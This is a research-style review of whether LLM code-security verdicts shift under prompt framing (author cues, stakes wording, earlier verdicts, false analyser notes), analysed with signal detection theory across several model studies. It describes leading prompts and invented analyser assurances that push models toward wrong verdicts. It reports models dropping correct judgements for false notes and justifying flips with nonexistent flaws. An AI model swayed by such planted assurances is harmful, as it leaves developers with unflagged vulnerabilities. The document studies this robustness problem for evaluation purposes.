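# Whether Reasoning Models and Larger Models Are Less Swayed by Framing When Judging Code Security

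## What framing sensitivity means for a vulnerability verdict

Software developers increasingly ask large language models to check source code for security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker read data, crash a program or take control of it. The model's answer, that the code is vulnerable or that it is safe, is a vulnerability verdict. Whether a flaw exists depends on the code and the system around it, so the wording of the request should not change the verdict, but it often does. Framing is anything in the prompt other than the code, such as the phrasing of the question, the stakes it mentions, the author it names or the result of an earlier check. Framing sensitivity is how much the verdicts on identical code change when only the framing changes.

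Two developments might reduce framing sensitivity. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each generation of models tends to be larger and better trained than the last. Whether either helps has to be tested, and the results are easy to misread, because a model can keep the same verdict when the framing changes for reasons unrelated to understanding the code.

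### The task and its test material

Earlier work on automated detection treated a detector as a function from code to verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as f(C, S), which takes a context C as well as a code snippet S and returns 1 for vulnerable or 0 for safe. If S stays fixed while C changes, any systematic difference in verdicts comes from the context. The paper's neutral context is a single sentence that asks the model to review the code and identify whether it is safe or vulnerable. Review tools in actual use rarely send so little context. PR-Agent, for instance, puts the title, branch name and description of a proposed change, all written by the person proposing it, into the same prompt as the code.

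To score verdicts, researchers need code whose status they already know, and two public catalogues help them find it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry is a numbered record of one known vulnerability in one product. For example, CVE-2024-56143 is an authorization bypass in the open-source project strapi. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry describes a type of flaw, such as CWE-787, writing outside the bounds of a buffer, or CWE-89, SQL injection. When maintainers fix a CVE, they usually publish the fix as a commit, a recorded change to the code. The function or file just before that commit is used as the vulnerable example and the version just after it as the safe one, forming a vulnerable–patched pair.

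This method's weakness is that a repair often changes neighbouring code that was never vulnerable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 25% and 60% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct in four datasets that labelled every changed function vulnerable. Their own dataset, PrimeVul, labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one the commit changed, or if its description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function (or names its file, and the commit changed nothing else in that file). Manual checks on samples confirmed 86% of the labels under the first rule and 92% under the second. PrimeVul holds 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C and C++ functions, and 5,480 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text.

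Ding and colleagues report 140 CWEs, while *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) counts 94 in the released version. The paired test set used in most framing experiments has 435 pairs, although the original paper reports 564. In a sample of 200 of these pairs, *SBVUL* (2026) found that the vulnerable functions had a median length of 96 lines and a maximum of 2,411.

CrossVul, another dataset built this way, contains 13,738 pairs of whole files from CVE repairs in several programming languages. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 of these pairs. Their median file has 707 lines and their median patch changes five, so a correct verdict can depend on a few lines among several hundred. Long files can also contain bugs unrelated to the CVE. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 flags that models had raised on patched files and found that a quarter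 identified real bugs of this kind. The share was highest, at 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model. A "false positive" on a patched file is therefore sometimes a correct answer. The two datasets are also not fully independent, because Ding and colleagues merged CrossVul's commits into PrimeVul along with those of three other collections.

### Rewording, asserting and rewriting

Three kinds of disturbance can shift a verdict, and a good detector should handle each differently.

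One pair of prompts from Shahriar and colleagues asks the model either to verify that a snippet follows secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them. They concede that these tasks are not quite the same, so one could defend a small difference in verdicts. Their other pair keeps the task the same and changes only the stakes, mentioning either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage that a missed vulnerability causes, so a difference in verdicts is hard to defend.

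A leading prompt goes further by asserting the answer, so that it presupposes the verdict. The strongest version in the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues states that the file is free of the type of vulnerability it contains. A false assurance is a false claim that the code is safe or that a needed check exists. A false alarm is a false claim that the code is unsafe or that a check is missing. Some assertions give only a verdict, which a model can test only by auditing the code again. Others make specific claims about the code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gives the model notes in the style of an automated code analyser. One of the false notes claims that line 12 of a function checks that a variable, `pps_id`, is not negative, but line 12 reads `return -1;`, so reading that line is enough to refute the note.

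Rewriting the code changes the program's text but not its behaviour, and leaves the prompt's wording alone. In *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* (December 2023), Ullah, Han and colleagues renamed functions and variables, altered whitespace and added library functions. The simplest case is renaming `len` to `n` throughout a function. Such edits should not change the verdict even if they alter hundreds of characters, whereas a patch should flip it even if it alters only a few. A detector that responds mainly to surface text will change its verdict after a renaming and keep it after a patch.

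The line between code and framing is not perfectly clear. A code comment saying that a length has already passed a bounds check does not change what the program does, but it asserts the answer as plainly as a sentence in the prompt would.

### Discrimination and willingness to flag

Two rates describe a detector's performance. Recall (H) is the share of vulnerable code that the model flags, and the false positive rate (F) is the share of patched or safe code that it flags. Neither is informative alone, since a program that always prints "vulnerable" has perfect recall.

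Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates what the two rates mix together. It assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence in the observer, and that the observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence from vulnerable code and from safe code forms two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks is discrimination, d′ ("d prime"). The position of the threshold, relative to the point where the curves cross, is the criterion c, which here measures willingness to flag:

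d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. A negative c means that the observer leans towards yes, which here is "vulnerable". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.00 and c is −0.50, which describes a good observer who leans towards yes. They also give an example close to the present subject, in which instructions to a jury about reasonable doubt change the jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

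Researchers now apply the same two formulas to language models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), for example, applies them to refusals of unsafe requests. An invented example shows why the separation matters for code. Suppose a model judges 100 vulnerable–patched pairs under three prompts.

| Prompt | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
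|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | 50% | 67% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Reassuring, same effect on all code | 50% | 16% | 67% | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| Reassuring, effect on vulnerable code only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both reassuring prompts cost the model 34 points of recall, and a study that reported recall alone would treat them as equally harmful. In the middle row, however, the model also stops flagging 34 patched functions. It has become more reluctant, and a prompt that leans the other way would restore the lost detections. In the bottom row the reassurance has removed the model's ability to tell vulnerable code from its repair, and no adjustment of the threshold brings that back. (Criterion c moves there too, because a one-sided fall in recall registers in both measures.)

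Many studies report gaps in percentage points instead of d′. Shahriar and colleagues subtract recall under a reassuring prompt from recall under an alarming one, and do the same for the false positive rate. When the two gaps are about equal, they conclude that the cue changed the model's willingness to flag code, not its ability to detect vulnerabilities. This inference is more reliable when the rates are near the middle of the scale than when they are near 0% or 100%. For example, if recall falls from 98% to 88% and the false positive rate falls from 60% to 50%, both gaps are 10 points, but d′ drops from 1.80 to 1.18.

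As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, d′ is free of response bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers alone. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version that allows unequal widths, but it needs graded confidence ratings, which most vulnerability studies do not collect. Where a model does produce a score, researchers can use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

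How well a model separates vulnerable code from safe code depends a good deal on which safe examples are used. In *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), a small model reached an AUC of 0.73 when the safe examples were other benign functions, but only 0.56 when they were patched versions of the vulnerable functions. A d′ measured with one kind of safe example is therefore a poor guide to d′ with the other.

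### The ceiling, the noise and the trouble with accuracy

A model that already flags nearly every file has almost no room to move further towards "vulnerable", so a small change under an alarming prompt doesn't show that it is robust to framing. This ceiling problem is common. Under the neutral prompt used by Alexopoulos and colleagues, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the patched files. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the patched ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.06.

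The ceiling also hides some of the effect of reassuring prompts. If a cue raises c by half a unit in every model, a model with 98% recall drops to 94%, while one with 50% recall drops to 31% and looks nearly five times as suggestible. Anything that makes a model readier to flag code can therefore look like resistance to false assurances. If reasoning has that effect, comparing recall alone will make reasoning models look more resistant than they are. At 100% recall, d′ cannot be computed because z(1) is infinite. The usual log-linear correction adds 0.5 to each count before computing the rates, but the result then depends on the sample size, so 50 flags out of 50 give a z of 2.33 and 100 out of 100 give 2.58.

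Liu and Gao address the ceiling with a measure they call direction-aware. They also need it because their false assurances exist only for vulnerable functions and their false alarms only for patched ones, so no single prompt condition yields both H and F. Using true notes about the same operations as a baseline, they measure how far a false note moves verdicts towards its claim. The assurance shift is the share of vulnerable functions that the model clears with the false note, minus the share that it clears with the true one. The alarm shift is the same difference in flags on patched functions. The asymmetry is the assurance shift minus the alarm shift. It is zero when the model follows both kinds of falsehood equally, as it would if the notes only changed its willingness to flag. The measure reduces the ceiling problem but does not remove it. If a model already flags 95% of patched functions,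 a false alarm can raise that rate by at most five points, however readily the model follows false notes. Liu and Gao acknowledge that the size of the asymmetry depends on this room.

Verdicts can also change when the prompt does not, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Ullah and colleagues found that every model they tested changed its answer between identical runs on at least one test. Setting the randomness control (the temperature) to zero reduces this variation but does not reliably remove it. The software that serves a model also matters. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, the same model with the same threshold on the same functions had 15% recall under one serving program and 20% under another. The AUCs were practically identical, so the difference was a small shift in how readily the model flagged code, and the prompt did not cause it.

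Noise inflates apparent framing effects in two ways. First, if a model gives its usual verdict nine times in ten, two identical runs will disagree on 18% of the functions, and a careless experimenter could attribute all of that to a change in wording. Second, testing only the vulnerable functions that a model caught on a first run exaggerates the effect further. If the model flags each vulnerable function with a probability of 70%, it will miss 30% of the selected ones when the same prompt is run again. Liu and Gao found that neutral changes to the prompt flipped verdicts about as often as the false notes did, so they dropped an explanation based on flip rates.

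Repeated runs and paired tests help distinguish framing effects from chance variation. Shahriar and colleagues ran a subset of 360 functions three times to obtain confidence intervals, then ran it again at temperature zero. They also used McNemar's test, which uses only the functions whose verdict changed to test whether the changes lean in one direction more than expected by chance.

Accuracy, the figure that benchmarks report most often, doesn't show H and F separately. On balanced pairs it equals 0.5 + (H − F)/2, according to a University of Birmingham summary of detection theory, so it stays the same when a change of prompt moves H and F by the same amount. The top two rows of the table show this, as does a real case from outside code. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies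 are 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely calls the tool and the other calls it on most examples.

Accuracy is misleading on unbalanced data. Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul and measured 97.02% accuracy on the full test set, where nearly all functions are benign. The same model judged both versions in a pair correctly only 2.30% of the time and called both benign 88.30% of the time. They propose sorting pairs into four outcomes and counting each: both verdicts right, both versions flagged, both versions cleared, or the two verdicts reversed. Flagging everything, clearing everything and guessing at random all give 50% accuracy on pairs, but the four counts distinguish these strategies.

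### Reasoning, effort and scale

A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its answer. In some models the user can switch this off, so the same model can be tested with and without it. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much of this text the model produces. Asking any model to think step by step is an older and separate technique, though the two overlap in practice. Liu and Gao's prompt asks every model to reason step by step, so even their models "without reasoning" write some, and the comparison measures what trained reasoning adds. Shahriar and colleagues cap the visible explanation at ten words, which leaves a model that does not reason beforehand almost no room to work anything out.

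Liu and Gao ran their reasoning models at the low effort setting because, at the default one, the models often reached the limit of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) before giving a verdict. Their findings about reasoning therefore apply to a modest amount of it.

Scale means a model's size, usually counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the computing power used to train it. For most commercial models the developer publishes neither, so researchers fall back on release date and price, which are poor substitutes. For example, the six models tested by Alexopoulos and colleagues include Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 comes from a later generation and a more expensive tier, had different training data and different training in how to respond to users, and can reason at length if the user turns that on. If it proves less swayed by framing, any of these differences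 could be responsible. A newer model may also have seen the repaired version of the test code in training, and Alexopoulos and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out that a model recognises the code.

The effect of size is easier to study in open models, because their sizes are public. Dong and colleagues tested 44 of them, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and nearly all with reasoning off, on whether a physical tool suits a situation. Within a family, discrimination generally rose with size, but size did not determine the criterion, which is how readily a model says yes. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, where zero is neutral and positive means reluctant to say yes. A change in training between the releases evidently made a reluctant model eager to say yes. These questions are far from code security, but the result is reason enough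 to distrust any claim that a larger model is steadier if the claim rests on recall alone.

### Checking the claim or defending it

There are two competing expectations about how reasoning affects a model's response to a leading prompt. The hopeful one is that reasoning lets the model test the prompt's claim. A model that answers immediately has to weigh the note about line 12 at the same time as everything else, whereas a model that reasons can check line 12, see that it only returns a value, and discard the note. If so, more reasoning effort should reduce framing sensitivity, at least where the code contains enough evidence to refute the claim.

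The other expectation is that extra reasoning gives the model more room to defend whatever the prompt presupposed. If told that a function is safe, the model would look for guards, find something that resembles one, and write a fluent post-hoc justification for a verdict that something other than the code had already settled. A preliminary experiment by Liu and Gao gives this view some support. When they asked deepseek-chat to predict what Python programs would print, none of its 337 checkable statements about program structure was wrong. When the same model audited 30 PrimeVul pairs with an analyser's notes in the prompt, its local reading was again almost always correct, and its mistakes were omissions and misjudgements. In several cases it abandoned a correct judgement in favour of a note. If a model already reads code accurately but weighs the evidence badly, more reading may not help.

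Comparing a model's responses to true and false claims about the same operation can tell these expectations apart. If the model checks claims, it should keep relying on true assurances and drop false ones, and the gap between its responses should widen as its reasoning effort rises. If it defends claims, it should treat both kinds alike, perhaps more firmly the longer it reasons. Bare verdicts and remarks about an author's seniority are weaker tests because they contain no specific statement to check. A single model may also check claims of danger and defend claims of safety, since Liu and Gao found that models dispute false alarms far more often than false assurances.

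## Author, stakes, earlier verdicts and prompt style across models

Shahriar and colleagues ran the broadest test of how far such cues move a vulnerability verdict. They showed the same code to eight models and changed only the sentence that introduced it. Five of the models have published weights (LLaMA 4 Maverick, LLaMA 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3), and three are proprietary (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The C and C++ code comes from the 435 vulnerable–patched pairs in the PrimeVul test set. The 1,242 Java and 970 Python functions come from CleanVul and are all vulnerable, so for those two languages the study measures recall but not false positives.

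### Six pairs of prompts

The cues concern the author, the stakes or the task, and an earlier verdict, with two wordings of each kind. One author cue attributes the code to either a principal security engineer formerly at Google's Project Zero, a well-known vulnerability research team, or a newly hired junior developer. The other, which is unrelated to security, attributes it to either a long-time contributor with a record of making the code faster or a first-time contributor whose last submission elsewhere failed because it was inefficient.

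The stakes wording (delays or damage) and the task wording (compliance or violations) are the two pairs already described. The earlier-verdict cue is an explicit statement that an automated analysis marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. Its milder version states only that the code passed or did not pass the checks a project runs before accepting a change.

Each wording therefore has a reassuring and an alarming version, and the recall gap is recall under the alarming version minus recall under the reassuring one, in percentage points. For example, LLaMA 4 flagged 90.3% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions after the sentence about damage and 54.0% after the sentence about delays, a gap of 36.3 points. A positive gap means recall moved in the direction of the cue, and a negative gap means it moved the other way. The table gives the gaps for C and C++, with each model's recall and false positive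 rate under the neutral prompt.

| Model | Neutral recall / false positives (%) | Author, security record | Author, efficiency record | Stakes | Task | Earlier verdict | Pre-merge checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | 91.3 / 90.8 | 12.6 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.2 / 49.4 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 40.9 | 20.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6 / 83.1 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 26.0 | −9.4 | 21.6 |
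| Qwen3 Coder | 39.3 / 38.2 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6 / 27.9 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 25.4 | 16.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1 / 86.0 | −4.4 | 1.1 | 21.5 | 11.5 | −9.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 / 80.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 / 63.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 10.1 |

Stakes and task wording moved every model in the expected direction, in all three languages. Of the 144 recall gaps, 133 were statistically significant under McNemar's test. In the repeated runs on the smaller subset, which left out Gemini, 37 of 42 gaps had confidence intervals that excluded zero. The exceptions were all GPT 5.2 or Claude under author or pre-merge cues. The standard deviation of the gaps between runs averaged 3.3 points, so the smallest entries in the table are indistinguishable from noise. Temperature made little difference,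 with an average gap of 18.5 points at zero and 19.7 at 0.2, the setting used in the rest of the study.

The stakes gap came almost entirely from the reassuring sentence about delays, which lowered recall by an average of 25.4 points from its neutral level, while the sentence about damage left it unchanged. This is probably because a request for a security review already implies that missed flaws do harm, whereas the harm from false alarms is a new consideration. Task wording showed the opposite pattern, as asking for violations raised recall by 16.1 points and asking for compliance lowered it by only 3.5.

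### Are the proprietary models steadier?

Shahriar and colleagues divide each recall gap by the model's neutral recall and average the result over languages and wordings. On that measure, the open models were about 1.7 times as susceptible as the proprietary ones to stakes and task wording, 2.4 times as susceptible to earlier verdicts and 6 times as susceptible to author cues. Some models differed greatly from these averages. When told that an automated analysis had already given a verdict, Claude moved by 28.1 points, three times as far as LLaMA 4 and further than any model except LLaMA 3.3.

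Dividing by neutral recall also favours models that flag almost everything. GPT 5.2 and Gemini have neutral recall of 90% or more, so the division barely changes their gaps, while it triples the gap for DeepSeek, whose neutral recall is 33%. The 100% ceiling on recall also compresses the gaps of GPT 5.2 and Gemini in percentage points. The criterion c from detection theory is less affected by either problem and can be calculated from the published rates. The next table shows how far c moved between the two stakes sentences in C and C++.

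| Model | Recall, reassuring (%) | Recall, alarming (%) | Shift in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 10.6 | 45.5 | 1.23 |
| LLaMA 4 | 54.0 | 90.3 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 16.7 | 42.2 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 93.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT 5.2 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 50.9 | 80.6 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.5 | 40.3 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5 | 67.1 | 0.42 |

On this scale, GPT 5.2 and Gemini moved about as far as Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model, and further than DeepSeek. Only Claude moved clearly less than the open models.

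GPT 5.2 flags 70% of the Java functions under the neutral prompt, so its flag rate has more room to change than in C. Its stakes gap grows to 28.3 points in Java, while LLaMA 4's shrinks to 16.0. The average stakes gap in Java is 21.6 points for the proprietary models and 19.9 for the open ones, and in Python it is 19.9 and 22.2, respectively. For this kind of cue, the proprietary models' apparent advantage is mostly confined to C and C++, where two of the three are near the ceiling.

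The proprietary models' resistance to author cues is more convincing. In C and C++, their author gaps were at most 4.4 points in either direction, while every open model had a gap of at least 11.2. LLaMA 4 and Mistral Small 3 also have high neutral recall, but author cues moved them by 13 to 26 points, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the whole difference.

These results don't isolate the effect of size, because no two of the eight models differ only in size. The open models show little sign of a trend with size. Four of the six wordings swayed LLaMA 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, more than the smaller Mistral Small 3. LLaMA 4 is a generation newer than LLaMA 3.3 and followed earlier verdicts much less, but the stakes sentences swayed it just as much.

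### Recall and false positives moved together

Shahriar and colleagues' central result is that the cues changed how readily a model labeled code vulnerable without making it any better at telling vulnerable code from its repair. For each of the 48 combinations of model and wording in C and C++, they compared the recall gap with the matching gap in false positives. A straight line fitted to the 48 points has a slope of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073), and the correlation is 0.965. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra point of recall came with an extra point of false positives.

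This conclusion is right, but for most of these models it was nearly guaranteed. A model that cannot distinguish the two versions of a function will flag equal shares of both under any prompt, so its points will fall on a line of slope 1. The neutral rates in the first table give a d′ between −0.06 and 0.14 for the five open models, which means they could barely distinguish the versions even without a cue.

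The proprietary models are a better test, since their neutral d′ is about 0.2 for GPT 5.2, 0.3 for Claude and 0.5 for Gemini. An earlier verdict clearly changed Claude's willingness to flag code, while its d′ stayed between 0.25 and 0.27. Marking the code SAFE lowered recall from 73% to 61% and the false positive rate from 63% to 51%, moving c from −0.48 to −0.16. Marking it VULNERABLE raised recall to 89% and the false positive rate to 84%, moving c to −1.11.

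With stakes wording, Gemini's d′ fell from 0.5 under the neutral prompt to about 0.2 after the sentence about delays and 0.4 after the sentence about damage. Claude's fell from 0.3 to about 0.1 and zero, respectively. Each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so no single drop is conclusive. But Shahriar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether each cued prompt raised recall by more than it raised false positives, relative to the neutral prompt. It did in 14 of the 48 combinations, all from open models. For the models that could tell vulnerable code from safe code to some degree, the neutral prompt was usually best. The slope of 0.994 does not show this because it compares the two cued prompts with each other.

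Moving the threshold could be defended as sensible, because detection theory recommends it when new information makes a flaw more likely, and an analyser's warning is such information. Shahriar and colleagues answer that a warning should lead to closer reading, which would not raise false positives, and that a reassuring cue removes no vulnerability yet often pushes recall below its level under neutral framing. They add that models often explained a flipped verdict by naming a flaw that did not exist.

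The answer does not fully meet the objection when the cue is an earlier verdict or the author's experience, because a reviewer who reasonably gives weight to an analyser's warning will also raise more false alarms. It does meet the objection for the two stakes sentences. Both are true of every code review, so the model learns nothing new from them about the function or the cost of a mistake, yet this cue had the largest average effect.

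### Reversed and cancelled responses

GPT 5.2 sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from the one the cue suggested. It flagged 94.0% of the vulnerable functions when the prompt credited them to the former Project Zero engineer, compared with 90.1% under the neutral prompt and 89.6% when it credited them to the junior developer. It flagged 23 vulnerable functions only when they were credited to the engineer, and 5 only when they were credited to the junior developer.

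The same model flagged less code when given an explicit VULNERABLE label. Its recall fell from 90.1% to 81.1% and its false positive rate from 86.0% to 77.7%, while a SAFE label changed recall by a quarter of a point. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the explicit label made the model suspicious, but they did not test this, and they list the causes of reversed responses as an open question. The false positive rate fell along with recall, so this reversal, too, was mainly a change in how readily the model flagged code.

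Mistral Small 3 moved in the opposite direction to the framing in one wording but not the other. Its recall was 9.4 points lower when the code was labeled VULNERABLE than when it was labeled SAFE, but 21.6 points higher when it was told the code had failed its pre-merge checks than when it was told the code had passed. Checking the claim against the code would not produce this pattern, because both wordings imply the same thing about identical code. A negative gap is therefore not a sign of robustness. The study's susceptibility figures use absolute values because gaps of opposite sign would otherwise cancel in an average.

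Opposite changes can also cancel out within a single gap. Claude flagged 12 vulnerable functions only under the junior developer's name and 15 only under the engineer's, which left a gap of just −0.7 on the first author cue. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects of nearly equal size, but chance could also produce it, and they do not report how often identical runs disagreed. If each of Claude's verdicts departed from its usual answer about 3% of the time, two runs of an identical prompt would disagree on about 27 of the 435 functions.

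Comparing both versions with the neutral prompt gives better evidence that the cue affected Claude. Naming the engineer raised recall from 73.1% to 83.2%, and naming the junior developer raised it to 82.5%. The false positive rate rose even more, from 63.5% to 79.5% with the engineer and 77.9% with the junior developer. Claude was more inclined to flag code when the prompt mentioned either person. The recall gap between the two cued prompts doesn't show this change because recall rose by similar amounts under both.

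### Bugs that require tracing

The cues affected some kinds of bug more than others. Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common CWE types in the test set into two groups. A reader can often recognise the first group, which includes out-of-bounds writes, from surface patterns. Recognising the second, which includes division by zero, requires following the program's state, the lifetime of objects or the conditions on a calculation. The two researchers agreed on 13 of the 14 types and settled the last by discussion.

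Author cues moved recall about twice as much for bugs that need tracing as for other bugs, by an average of 17.0 points against 8.6. The ratio was 1.6 for earlier verdicts (16.8 points against 10.5) and 1.3 for task wording (23.2 against 18.0). Stakes wording moved recall by about the same amount for both groups (25.7 points against 24.8).

The paper's explanation is that a `memcpy` call without a length check is a strong signal of a bug whoever wrote it, while a function that looks mostly correct leaves the model close to its decision threshold, where a small influence can change the verdict. This is plausible, but part of the difference may be a ceiling effect. Averaged over four of the models, neutral recall was 90.8% for the easily recognised bugs and 79.2% for the rest. Shifting c by the same half unit for both groups would lower recall by about 11 points in the first and 17 in the second,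 a ratio of 1.5 even if the models were equally susceptible on both.

The sorting of bugs is also debatable. It puts use-after-free among those that need tracing and double free among the recognisable ones, although both depend on whether earlier code has already released the memory.

If the paper's explanation is correct, reasoning models may be less swayed by framing. A model that works through the states of a function could resolve an ambiguous case, leaving a cue less room to change the verdict. The benefit should be largest for bugs that need tracing and for cues about authors and earlier verdicts. It should be smaller for stakes wording, such as a sentence about pipeline delays, which lowered detection by similar amounts in both groups of bugs, about 30 and 27 points below neutral, even when the flaw was obvious.

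### How much the models could reason

The study cannot test that expectation because its prompt left little room for reasoning. The prompt required a single structured answer, with no text before it and an explanation of at most ten words. Models could reason before the verdict only in the hidden stage that reasoning models have, and neither the paper nor its appendix gives the reasoning settings.

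GPT 5.2's reasoning effort defaults to "none", its lowest setting, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, lists four higher settings, up to "xhigh". If the researchers kept the default, GPT 5.2 gave its verdicts without reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have reasoned before answering. The researchers left it out of the repeated runs because it took so long, though slow service would explain the delay equally well. If GPT 5.2 answered at once and Gemini reasoned first, their nearly identical shifts under stakes wording (0.79 and 0.80) would be evidence that reasoning doesn't protect against framing. The comparison is very weak evidence, because it depends on guesses about both models' settings and the models differ in many other respects.

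### Prompt style in five small models

All of these cues are single sentences placed around a fixed request, but the form of the request can also vary. *PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,074 code samples in 16 languages from the repairs of 1,000 CVEs, about half from before the repair and half from after it. It tested five open models on them: Mistral, Gemma 7B, CodeLlama 7B, Falcon 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

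Each model received five styles of prompt. The first was a bare question, and the second added a few labelled examples. The third asked for step-by-step reasoning ("chain-of-thought" prompting), and the fourth, the adaptive prompt, asked for it only where the code seemed to need it. The fifth used the majority vote from five answers to the adaptive prompt.

Changing the prompt style raised or lowered the flagging rates for vulnerable and repaired code together, as the single-sentence cues had. CodeLlama flagged 86% of the vulnerable samples and 89% of the repaired ones with the bare question, but 28% and 29% with the adaptive prompt. Gemma flagged 6% of both with the adaptive prompt, and 42% and 44% when asked to reason step by step. The sample was balanced, so chance precision, the share of flagged samples that were vulnerable, is 0.5. Precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in 24 of the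 25 combinations of model and prompt style. The exception, Gemma with labelled examples, reached 0.65 but flagged fewer than 300 samples.

The study does not show whether larger models vary less, because all five models it tested have about 7 billion parameters. Even so, the gap in recall between a model's best and worst prompt styles was 16 points for Mistral and 59 for CodeLlama, so something other than size, presumably training, explains much of the difference. Camarato and colleagues warn that larger or proprietary models might behave differently. They also cite Sclar and others, who found that neither scale nor instruction tuning reliably removed the accuracy swings caused by prompt format.

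*PromptAudit* also does not measure the effect of reasoning before a verdict, although step-by-step prompting had the best average scores. By default, every prompt required the verdict on the first line, with any explanation after it. The explanation came too late to affect the verdict, so the request for reasoning was just another variation in wording.

Camarato and colleagues also tried the opposite order, with the verdict last, on 1,232 samples. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.40 to 0.34, and the share of responses without a usable verdict rose from 9% to 33%. They take this as evidence that the explanations in the default order are not mere rationalisations. A simpler explanation is that they limited every response to 250 tokens, so models that explained themselves at length may have run out of space before giving a verdict.

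The subset results also cast doubt on the finer rankings. Camarato and colleagues chose the subset to mirror the full collection, but with the verdict first in both cases, CodeLlama's F1 score under the adaptive prompt was 0.36 on the full collection and 0.63 on the subset. Under the majority vote, 49% of its responses on the full collection had no verdict, compared with 6% on the subset. These differences are too large to support a claim about which prompt style is best. The finding that recall and false positives move together is more reliable, since it appears in all five models on the full collection.

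## The same model with reasoning on and off

The eight-model comparison gave the models almost no room to reason before the verdict. A direct test of whether reasoning protects a model from framing would run the same model with reasoning on and off, on the same code, with a claim in the prompt that the model could check against that code. Liu and Gao (October 2026) come closest to this. They ran DeepSeek's flash model with reasoning off, under the vendor's name deepseek-chat, and with reasoning on, under the name deepseek-flash. The comparison is part of a much larger study of 916 vulnerable–patched pairs, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, which helps to explain the result.

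### Notes that differ only in their truth

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser for C and C++ so that they would know which notes were true without checking each warning by hand, as they would have had to with a production tool. It reads one function at a time and lists the operations that could go wrong, such as array indexing, memory copies, frees and divisions. A "holds here" line gives the conditions that hold on every path to an operation. For instance, after `if (c) return;`, `c` is false for the rest of the function. A "concern" line names something the function does not guarantee, such as a lower bound on an index. The analyser ignores the surrounding program, and the prompt includes this caveat.

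The main study set has 187 PrimeVul pairs from 60 projects. Each has a flaw of a kind that can occur within a single function, such as an out-of-bounds write or a null-pointer dereference, and neither version is longer than 150 lines. Liu and Gao counted a note as relevant if its operation was within a few lines of the patch's changes and it included a name that appears in the changed lines. They did not show the model the patch.

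Each false assurance starts from the vulnerable version and replaces each relevant concern with an invented guarantee that cites a real line number. Each false alarm starts from the patched version, restores the concerns that the patch removed, and deletes the "holds here" lines that would contradict them. Where the patch removed no concern, the false alarm instead includes a statement that an existing check does not protect its operation. A careful reader of the function can refute either kind. The method produced false assurances for 83 vulnerable functions and false alarms for 97 patched ones.

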